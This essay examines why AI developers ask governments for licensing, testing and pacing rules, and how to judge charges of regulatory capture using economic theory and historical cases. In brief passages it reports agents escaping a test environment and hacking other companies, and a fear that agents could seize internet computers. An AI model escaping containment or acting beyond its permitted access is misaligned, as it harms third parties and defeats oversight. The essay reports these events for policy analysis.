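# Why AI companies might welcome state involvement, and how to tell safety from capture

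## What AI companies want from governments

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have asked governments to regulate them. In 2026 the requests went further, and some company heads now want officials to have the power to stop their companies from training or releasing a model. The same companies sell AI to ministries and armed forces, argue over whether one national law should replace the laws of individual US states, and want legal protection for slowing development together. Telephone companies, banks and arms makers had comparable dealings with the state in the twentieth century, and some ended up with protection from competitors as well as new duties.

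The requests are puzzling, because companies normally resist rules that cost them money. Yet *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a law that would let the government block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but start-ups cannot. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) likewise suggests that the companies may just want to cement their position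 and keep new competitors out.

### Who is asking, and the reasons they give

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft also takes part in the debate over rules. Chinese companies train strong models too, and American executives often cite them as a reason they cannot stop developing their own.

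These executives say they need the state partly because the harm from an AI accident would fall on outsiders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Most victims of such an accident would never have bought anything from the company responsible, so the fear of losing customers would do little, if anything, to make the company careful. In a mild case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve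 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The other reason companies might welcome state involvement is competition. Suppose two companies can each either spend six extra months on safety or press ahead. If both wait, the world is safer and neither loses ground. If only one waits, it loses customers and staff to the other, which releases its risky model anyway. Each therefore does better by pressing ahead whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies after more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone.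 An outside authority can solve this problem by binding all the companies at once.

How much a company can slow down by itself is debatable. VandeHei and Allen also reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, so a company can evidently slow down a little. The claim must be that it cannot do so alone for long.

Some people reject the premise. Sacks, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), said the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to developers. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, disputes the claim that AI that improves its own software will become an autonomous, all-powerful system.

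### Six forms of state involvement

"Regulation" covers only part of what companies seek or receive. State involvement takes six forms:

- Licence or approval. A company may not train or release a model until a state body, or an examiner that the state has authorised, clears it. When the check comes just before a wide release, the term is pre-release approval.
- Guarantee. The state promises to cover a company's debts if the company cannot pay them. Lenders sometimes expect a rescue without any such promise, and economists call that belief an implicit guarantee.
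- Procurement. The state buys what the company makes, for its offices or its armed forces. A very large customer can influence what a company builds and which of its rivals survive.
- Shareholding. The state owns part of the company and so takes a share of its profits and, usually, of its votes. It may instead hold a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions such as a sale to foreigners.
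- Federal rules in place of state ones. In the United States, Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Companies then follow one rulebook instead of up to fifty, and a great deal depends on how strict the one is.
- Permission to coordinate. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or when. The state can exempt an agreement from that law, for example an agreement to train new models more slowly.

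The companies do not agree on which of these they want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds that they differ most on slowing or stopping development. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release. Google prefers an industry-funded, government-supervised body to which developers would certify their own models, and it avoids giving officials broad discretion to refuse. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have a regulator license both the models and the data centres that train them.

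OpenAI's position is harder to determine. Pielemeier and colleagues describe it as wanting a stronger federal testing centre without having addressed whether that centre could halt a release. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September for evaluation "gates" before deployment, which would mean little unless someone could halt a release.

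The companies split along different lines on preemption. Anthropic opposes it unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal, while OpenAI treats state laws as steps towards an eventual national standard. It is therefore only loosely accurate to say that AI companies want regulation. Anthropic asks for the most demanding form of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a managed pace for the whole industry.

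### Some economics, with a bakery

Sacks's complaint rests on a few terms from economics. Picture a small town that has had one bakery for years. That bakery is the incumbent, the firm already established in the market. A loaf costs it $3 to make, including a normal return for the owner, and since nobody can undercut it the bakery charges $4. The extra dollar is rent, meaning profit above what the firm would earn under open competition. (It has nothing to do with what the baker pays the landlord.)

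The ovens also send smoke over the houses next door. The neighbours' coughs and dirty washing are an external harm, meaning a harm to people who neither bake nor buy the bread, and the $4 does not include it.

The town council now requires every bakery to run a smoke filter that costs $10,000 a year. The old bakery sells 100,000 loaves a year, so the filter adds ten cents to the cost of each. A newcomer that expects to sell 10,000 loaves would pay a dollar a loaf, which wipes out the dollar by which it could have undercut the old bakery. The rule makes the air cleaner, but it is also a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or prohibition that falls only, or more heavily, on newcomers.

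### What else a company might be after

A company can hold several motives at once, and the ones it announces need not be false for others to be present.

The most obvious thing AI companies might want is financial gain. Rules that keep rivals out protect profits, guarantees make borrowing cheaper, and government contracts bring in revenue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for that sale only days before it called in June for an option to pause. The timing proves little by itself. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would suit whoever was ahead, but warning that its products may escape control is an odd way for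 a company to attract investors, unless they take it as a boast about how powerful the products are.

Companies also want legitimacy, because a few unelected executives are making choices that may affect everyone. OpenAI itself argued in a June report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules. Government involvement also serves the companies' own interests, since a government that approved a model will share the blame if the model does harm.

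AI companies may also want protection from lawsuits. A developer whose model passed an official test can tell a court that it took proper care. Legislators sometimes go further and shield approved products from certain claims, as US law does for some medical devices. The amount of protection would depend on the wording of the statute, so the liability clauses of an AI bill deserve as much attention as its safety clauses.

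Lastly, a company may accept a rule because it fears something worse, such as a patchwork of state laws, a ban that follows a disaster, or a sudden order from the executive branch. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes such an order from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force one of Anthropic's models off the market with no due process for the company, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. After that, even a company with no concern for safety might prefer a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal.

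### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- May 2023: Altman tells a Senate panel that the government should license the most capable models.
- May 2023: Microsoft publishes its licensing plan.
- July 2023: Amodei testifies to the Senate in favour of regulation.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a model-safety bill that OpenAI had opposed.
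- July 2025: The US Senate strikes a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 2025: The Pentagon announces AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with frontier developers.
- August 2025: The US government agrees to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported.
- November 2025: OpenAI's finance chief floats a federal "backstop" for AI financing, then retracts the remark.
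- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden software flaws.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading laboratories publish the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.
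- September 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his plan for slowing the industry, and Altman agrees within hours.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind renew their calls for limits on the same day.

When VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December, Congress had passed none of the laws that the companies had asked for that autumn.

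### What a company intends and what an arrangement does

People who argue about these requests often confuse what the company hopes to get with who gains and who loses once the rule, contract or exemption is in place.

The baker in the earlier example might have lobbied for the filter rule herself, perhaps because she was ashamed of the smoke, or because she had heard that somebody was looking at an empty shop across the square. Either way, the air clears and the newcomer stays away. To learn her motive, one would ask whether she fitted a filter before the council made her, or whether she fought a version of the rule that was easier on small bakeries. One would judge the rule's effect separately, by measuring the smoke and counting the bakeries.

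Sacks's objection mixes purpose with result. The term "regulatory capture" at least suggests a purpose, but his evidence is about costs. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed expense of compliance and that the makers of many small custom models cannot. He could be right about this even if Amodei is sincere, but it depends on how legislators draft the law. Amodei's earlier testing proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. It would also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates have long warned about.

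Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone who cared only about safety might add that phrase to win over rivals and legislators, but someone who cared only about Anthropic's lead would also have good reason to add it.

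## What regulatory capture is and what would prove it

When Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", he used a term that economists and political scientists have argued over for more than fifty years. The worry is that an agency ends up serving the industry it should control. It is much less clear how often this happens or how anyone could prove it in a particular case.

### Why an industry might want regulation

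For most of the twentieth century, economists generally assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as smoke from a bakery's ovens. The Chicago economist George Stigler attacked that assumption in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He started from the power to coerce, which a state has and even the richest company lacks. An industry can profit from that power in four ways. The state can give it taxpayers' money or keep out new competitors. It can hold back a substitute or promote a product that people buy alongside the industry's own (butter producers, Stigler wrote, want less margarine and more bread). It can also fix prices so that firms do not undercut one another.

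Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. A cash subsidy is less attractive than it looks because it draws in new firms that claim a share. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with new ones.

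Oil refiners have far fewer votes than people who buy oil, so it is odd that a democracy would put up with this. Stigler's explanation was that buyers had much less reason to follow the issue. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, and hardly anyone studies import policy for that amount. Each refiner had enough money at stake to justify hiring lobbyists and paying for campaigns. The refiners were also few enough to organise, whereas in a large group each member can hope that the others will do the work. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries therefore angers all ten and gains few votes for it. Stigler concluded that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

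Stigler's evidence was suggestive at best. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Trucks threatened the railways mainly on short journeys, so Stigler expected low limits in states where rail hauls were short. He found that pattern, and he also found higher limits where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. His other test, on when states began to license eleven occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, and he admitted that more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

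*George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays on how the argument has aged. One contributor, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, admires the article but thinks Stigler overclaimed with the words "as a rule", since it is easy to find regulations that almost certainly have not benefited businesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the famous phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

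Stigler also observed that small firms often get more than their share from regulation, because politicians care about the number of firms as well as their size. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent. People who expect AI laws to favour the largest companies tend to overlook this pattern.

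### Politicians also need consumers

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained why politicians stop short of giving an industry everything it wants, which Stigler had not fully done. He treated consumers as a second source of political support. They are badly organised, but they notice large price rises. A politician who sets a price therefore loses some support for every cent he adds and gains some for every dollar of profit he allows the industry.

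In the bakery example, suppose the town council now sets the price of bread. A loaf still costs $3 to make, and people buy 10,000 more loaves a year for every ten cents the price falls. At $4 the baker sells 100,000 loaves and makes $100,000, the most she can make at any price. If the council cuts the price to $3.90, she sells 110,000 loaves at a profit of 90 cents each and makes $99,000. The cut costs her $1,000 and saves her existing customers $10,000, so even a council that strongly favored the baker would probably make it.

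Now start at the other end, with the price at $3 and no profit at all. If the council raises it to $3.10, the baker sells 190,000 loaves and makes $19,000. Her customers pay that $19,000, but it comes to a few dollars per household, and she is far more likely to remember it at election time. The council will settle somewhere in between, where

(support per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per extra cent on the price) = (support lost per extra cent on the price).

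At $4, raising the price by a cent adds no profit, so the left side is zero while the right side is not, and the council gains by cutting the price. The politician's preferred price is therefore below what a monopolist would charge and above what competition would produce.

On this account nearly every regulated industry gets something, so an industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture. Peltzman later conceded, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, that theories of this kind do badly at explaining why regulation begins. Industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist it at that stage. Businesses fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. Once a law existed, the industry usually had a large say in how officials applied it. Given that record, companies that ask for regulation before it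 exists are unusual, whatever their motives.

Evidence of regulatory capture remained patchy for decades. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the theory and the data, with an emphasis on utilities such as electricity. Theorists had by then worked out many ways for firms to sway a regulator, including the prospect of a job, selective information and threats, but Dal Bó judged that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce. Several years later, Moss and Carpenter quoted that judgment in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* and thought it still broadly correct.

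### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges capture should then be able to do three things:

- Give an account of what the public interest requires in this case, stated clearly enough that someone else could show it to be wrong.
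- Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the move, and that its efforts were strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Most accusations fail on the last of these. Stigler recommended a shortcut, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss reject it for a reason the economist Roger Noll gave: every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. A researcher using Stigler's method would conclude that the old bakery had secured the smoke rule, even if the neighbours wrote it.

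Even a damning document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

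*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases. Much influence happens in unrecorded conversations. The proof required should probably depend on how it will be used. The full standard seems fair for accusing a named company of capturing a named agency. A legislator deciding whether to bar officials from taking jobs in the industry they oversee doesn't need to wait for that much proof, because the ban is a precaution.

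### Degrees and kinds of capture

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. They express this as the benefits of a rule minus its ordinary costs and the damage done by the industry's influence. Capture is strong if the result is too low for the rule to be worth having.

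Suppose the smoke filters save the neighbours $50,000 a year in washing and doctors' bills and cost $10,000 a year, so the rule is worth $40,000 a year to the town. If the baker persuades the council to add a pointless clause that keeps newcomers out, and higher bread prices cost the town $25,000 a year, the rule is weakly captured but still worth $15,000 a year. If the clause costs $60,000 a year, the rule leaves the town $20,000 a year worse off, and the town should scrap it or start again.

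On this definition, capture might still be weak even if an industry wrote a regulation entirely for its own benefit. A critic of an AI regulation therefore has to argue separately that the companies wrote it and that the public is better off without it.

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe the opposite, corrosive capture, in which firms get officials to weaken a rule, leave it unenforced or abolish it. They suspect that this kind is now more common, partly because every firm in an industry wants lower costs, while a barrier to entry usually hurts some of them. Preemption has been one of the tools of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. An AI company that lobbied against state laws, or for a weak federal law to replace them, would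 therefore be as open to the charge of capture as one that lobbied for licensing.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the older kind of argument about AI. He expects that legislators who write special rules for new technology will end up with rules shaped by Google and Facebook, because a bad rule benefits a few companies while its costs are spread over everyone. He would rather rely on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. His use of Stigler is sound as a warning, but the same lopsided incentives apply when companies want no rule at all, so we cannot tell from the incentives alone which side of an argument the industry has captured.

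Two further terms describe how influence works, and either can lead to stricter or looser rules. One is information capture. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) worried about companies that send a regulator more technical material than anyone else can read or answer. An American agency must invite comments on a proposed rule and consider what it receives, with no limit on the amount. A company with a large staff can keep sending material for years, while a charity with two employees can't keep up and eventually stops checking what the company says.

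The legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler form, cultural capture, in the volume that Carpenter and Moss edited. Officials who spend their careers working with people from an industry may come to see its problems as those people do. They take no bribes and sincerely believe they are serving the public. This is easy to imagine in AI, where regulators and companies recruit from the same small pool of engineers, but it is nearly impossible to prove. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms deliberately tried to change how officials think and the public was worse off as a result.

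### What does not count

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and it can fail or push in a direction that helps everyone. In consultation, the state asks companies for their views, and an agency that skipped this would write worse rules. Officials should ask Anthropic how its models behave. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has argued, in the same edited volume, that regulators of complicated industries may have to rely on the industry for information, and that the results will then favour it somewhat. The public may still prefer this to a ban or to no regulation.

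An agency can listen to an industry without doing what it asks. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies mentioned a public comment in explaining a rule, they had made no matching change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court. But other researchers have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, so the comment process is more than a formality.

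The cases hardest to distinguish from capture are rules that benefit established firms but that those firms did not arrange. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more airwaves to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition, and historians long treated this as a classic case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the records and found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had pressed for the decision improperly. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted it.

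Carpenter offers a more general explanation in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. An honest drug regulator may have seen thirty products from an old company and none from a new one. The regulator is less uncertain about the old company, so it is reasonable to approve that company's next drug faster. Over the years old firms get faster decisions than new ones, which looks like favouritism. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's did. The incumbents who stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had fought both of them. An AI examiner who had already tested six models from OpenAI would have the same honest reason to clear the seventh more quickly than a start-up's first.

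### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) as the American case that probably comes closest to meeting their standard. For forty years, the CAB decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge.

Congress set up the agency that became the CAB through the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, and the airlines' trade association backed the law. The airlines had commercial reasons to support it. They had been bidding against each other for government airmail contracts, a practice Stigler says they quickly moved away from, and the Act gave existing carriers lasting rights to the routes they already flew. Legislators were responding to public fear after several bad crashes, one of which killed a senator in 1935, and to many people's belief that unlimited competition would bankrupt a young industry.

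Stigler observed in 1971 that the CAB had not allowed a new trunk line (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) since 1938. It did let smaller airlines run local services. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy investigated the CAB in 1975 and found that it had received 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974 and approved none.

Kennedy's investigators could also see fares set without the CAB, because it had authority only over flights between states. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco, charged roughly half what the CAB's airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere. The big airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic, so planes there flew fuller. That surely explains part of the gap. But Southwest Airlines was undercutting the same carriers within Texas, so the weather is a less convincing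 explanation.

The high fares did not make the airlines very rich. The CAB controlled prices but not the number of flights, so the airlines competed by flying more often, with better meals and emptier planes, and spent much of the extra revenue doing so.

In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which most of the large airlines had opposed, with United as the main exception. The CAB closed at the end of 1984. In its last years it looked little like a captured agency, since its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had begun to allow discounts and new routes before Congress acted. Lancieri and colleagues include Peltzman's account of a similar shift toward deregulation in railways and trucking. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then Republican leader in the House, killed a plan to deregulate both because members feared the truckers and their union. A few years later, as president, he asked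 his economists for a bill within 18 months. By then inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and the government was paying for a bankrupt railway.

Of the three requirements, the case that the CAB was captured does well on defining the public interest. Travellers wanted cheap flights. One could argue that Congress also wanted stable service to small towns, but the critics stated their view clearly enough to dispute. The evidence for a shift in policy is also good, though imperfect because nobody knows what fares a better regulator would have set.

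The case is weaker on intent and action. The airlines lobbied for the 1938 Act and against its repeal, but for the years between, critics mostly relied on the pattern of decisions. Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official, told the Senate in 1975 that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the firms they regulated. His generalisation is reasonable, but a board that sincerely feared ruinous competition would have turned away the same 79 applicants. Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of industry action strong enough to have caused the shift "remains elusive".

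If the best American example falls short, Sacks's charge against Amodei does not meet the standard either. Congress had not passed the law Amodei wanted, so no policy had shifted. At most, Sacks could accuse him of attempting capture, which would require evidence of Amodei's intent.

### What researchers have found about AI

Evidence about AI companies' influence on American policy is recent and indirect. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. In other words, most had corrosive capture in mind, and Sacks's worry about rules that only the largest companies can afford ranked lower among their concerns.

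Agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, the funding and steering of academic research in 10, and the control of information in nine. The prestige of people in the industry, which is close to Kwak's cultural capture, came up in seven, and influence over the media came up in seven.

These interviews help show where to look, but they record what informed people believe. Experts may share a belief because of what each has seen or because they have all read the same things. Seventeen is also a small sample. An expert who says that companies set the agenda has not shown that officials would otherwise have had a different one.

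Tran and colleagues collected the comments that people and organisations had sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information). They dropped submissions shorter than two pages, mass mailings and near-copies, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They then used AI models to extract every source the comments cited and to help sort the sources into research articles, legal material, government documents and websites, and they checked samples by hand.

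Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than comments of equal length from every other group except private individuals. University comments contained 2.4 times as many, civil society comments 2.3 times as many, and trade association comments 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. If companies were winning arguments by overwhelming officials with evidence, one might expect their comments to cite the most.

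Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work, which is a way of giving a regulator evidence that nobody independent has produced. About half of the business comments did this at least once, but so did comments of other kinds, and the differences between groups were not reliable. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for about 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Of the research that businesses cited from their own work, 64 per cent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

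Tran and colleagues think this complicates the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, and they are right to include the word "alone". Firms may leave the heavier work to trade associations, which usually speak for companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Wagner was concerned about sheer volume, which a comparison at equal length removes. Tran and colleagues also left out the reports that commenters attached to their submissions, yet a company might swamp an agency by attaching a two-hundred-page report. A citation count also misses technical claims that a company makes on its own authority, which only its own engineers could check.

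Neither study shows whether companies caused rules to change. Wei and colleagues asked people what they thought companies were doing, and Tran and colleagues measured what companies submitted. Neither followed a rule from its first draft to its last to see what changed and at whose request, and many of the 40 dockets have not led to a binding rule at all. To establish cause, a researcher would need successive drafts of a single AI rule, a record of the meetings and private messages between drafts, and some reason to think that officials would otherwise have written something different.

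## How a costly rule can help the firm that pays for it

The oil refiners in Stigler's example profited from a quota that cost them nothing. AI companies are asking for tests, audits and delays that they would have to pay for themselves, so anyone who accuses them of self-interest has to explain how they would profit. One answer is that a company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

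### When the price rises by more than the cost

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the tactic in its title with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones. The large firm loses money faster than its victims and may never win it back. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if every rival stays in business. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining hurt small producers more than big ones, because the small ones relied more on labour and the big ones on machinery. Government rules can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

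Suppose a large firm makes a product for $6 and sells 100 units at $10. Smaller rivals can make it for $10, so the large firm would lose its customers if it charged more than that. A new safety rule then adds $1 a unit to the large firm's cost and $3 to the rivals'. The rivals now have to charge $13, so the large firm can charge $13 too. It makes $6 a unit instead of $4, and if it still sells 100 units, its profit rises from $400 to $600.

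The firm may not keep all its buyers. At $13 it makes $6 a unit and has to sell 67 units to beat its old profit, so it is worse off if the higher price drives away more than a third of its buyers. It could charge less than $13 to keep some of them, but its profit could still fall. If it loses 20 sales for every dollar it charges above $10, its best price is $11. It then sells 80 units, makes $4 on each and earns $320, which is $80 less than before the rule.

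Salop and Scheffman's own model is more general. The smaller firms have a share of the market, and their costs go up as they produce more. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the market price rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, the price rises by

(rise in rivals' cost of making one more unit) ÷ (1 + D / ((1 − m) × S)).

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and S is the percentage by which the smaller firms raise their output in response to the same rise. In this example, the dominant firm has half the market, S is 1, and the rule again adds $1 a unit to the dominant firm's costs and $3 to the smaller firms'. If D is 0.5, the price rises by about $1.50 and the dominant firm gains 50 cents a unit. If D is 1, the price rises by $1 and it breaks even. If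 D is 2, the price rises by 60 cents and it loses 40 cents a unit.

In AI, the effect of such a rule depends largely on whether it covers the competitor that sets the price. If customers can switch to a foreign model or a free downloadable one whose maker isn't bound by the rule, the price will hardly move and the regulated company will bear the cost. A company that hoped to profit from the rule would therefore care a lot about who else it covered.

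Salop and Scheffman noted that a measure that raises costs for the dominant firm and the small ones alike may still raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot enter and buyers have few alternatives. Their later *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) adds that when rivals profit too, "collusive" may describe the conduct better than "predatory". It also contains cases in which the price falls because the rule makes the smaller firms respond more strongly to price.

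Both papers are about competition law, where the usual harm is a higher price. The 1986 paper has a term for effects outside the market, but Salop and Scheffman mostly set it aside. For a safety rule, that term would include the accidents the rule prevents.

### Costs that do not depend on sales

Most of the cost of an AI safety law would be fixed, like the cost of the bakery's smoke filter, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes roughly the same work whether ten people will use it or a hundred million. A fixed cost gives a company that stays in business no reason to change its prices, but it can change how many companies there are.

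Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even when its own cost rises as much as its rivals', or more, if a rival leaves the market or stays out of it. This is usually not true of a measure that raises the cost of each unit.

Suppose one firm alone in a market would make $36 million a year before fixed costs, while two would make $16 million each and three $9 million each. A standard textbook model of competition produces these proportions. If each firm has fixed costs of $10 million, two firms can survive with a profit of $6 million each, and a third firm would lose money. If a rule raises fixed costs to $17 million, two firms would lose $1 million each, so one leaves. The survivor then makes $19 million, more than triple its earlier profit, although the rule raised both firms' costs equally. If the rule had raised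 fixed costs only to $15 million, both firms would have stayed and each would have made $5 million less.

The firm that asked for the rule also has to be the one that survives. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals will expect it to stay in the market, since it would make no sense to pay to raise costs and then leave. The argument is persuasive for a firm with plenty of cash, but less so for one that depends on its next round of investment.

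Suppose a law imposes a fixed cost of $20 million a year on each AI developer, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, 4 per cent for one with $500 million and 40 per cent for one with $50 million. The largest company would barely notice the cost, and the smallest would probably close or stop making the kind of model the law covers.

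Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of what a frontier safety law costs a developer. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that AI laws in general could cost the economy billions of dollars but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It also has ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that two existing rules would take. Their estimates were much higher, but chatbot guesses about a company's paperwork are weak evidence.

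*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $2.1 million and GPT-4 at $41 million, and quotes Amodei's prediction that frontier models in 2024 would cost around $1 billion and the next generation perhaps $10 billion. An extra $20 million would have been about half the cost of training GPT-4, but it is 2 per cent of a $1 billion run. A company with $50 million in revenue and no outside money could not pay for such a run, with or without a safety law. The law could plausibly push out only the makers of smaller models, if it covers them at all.

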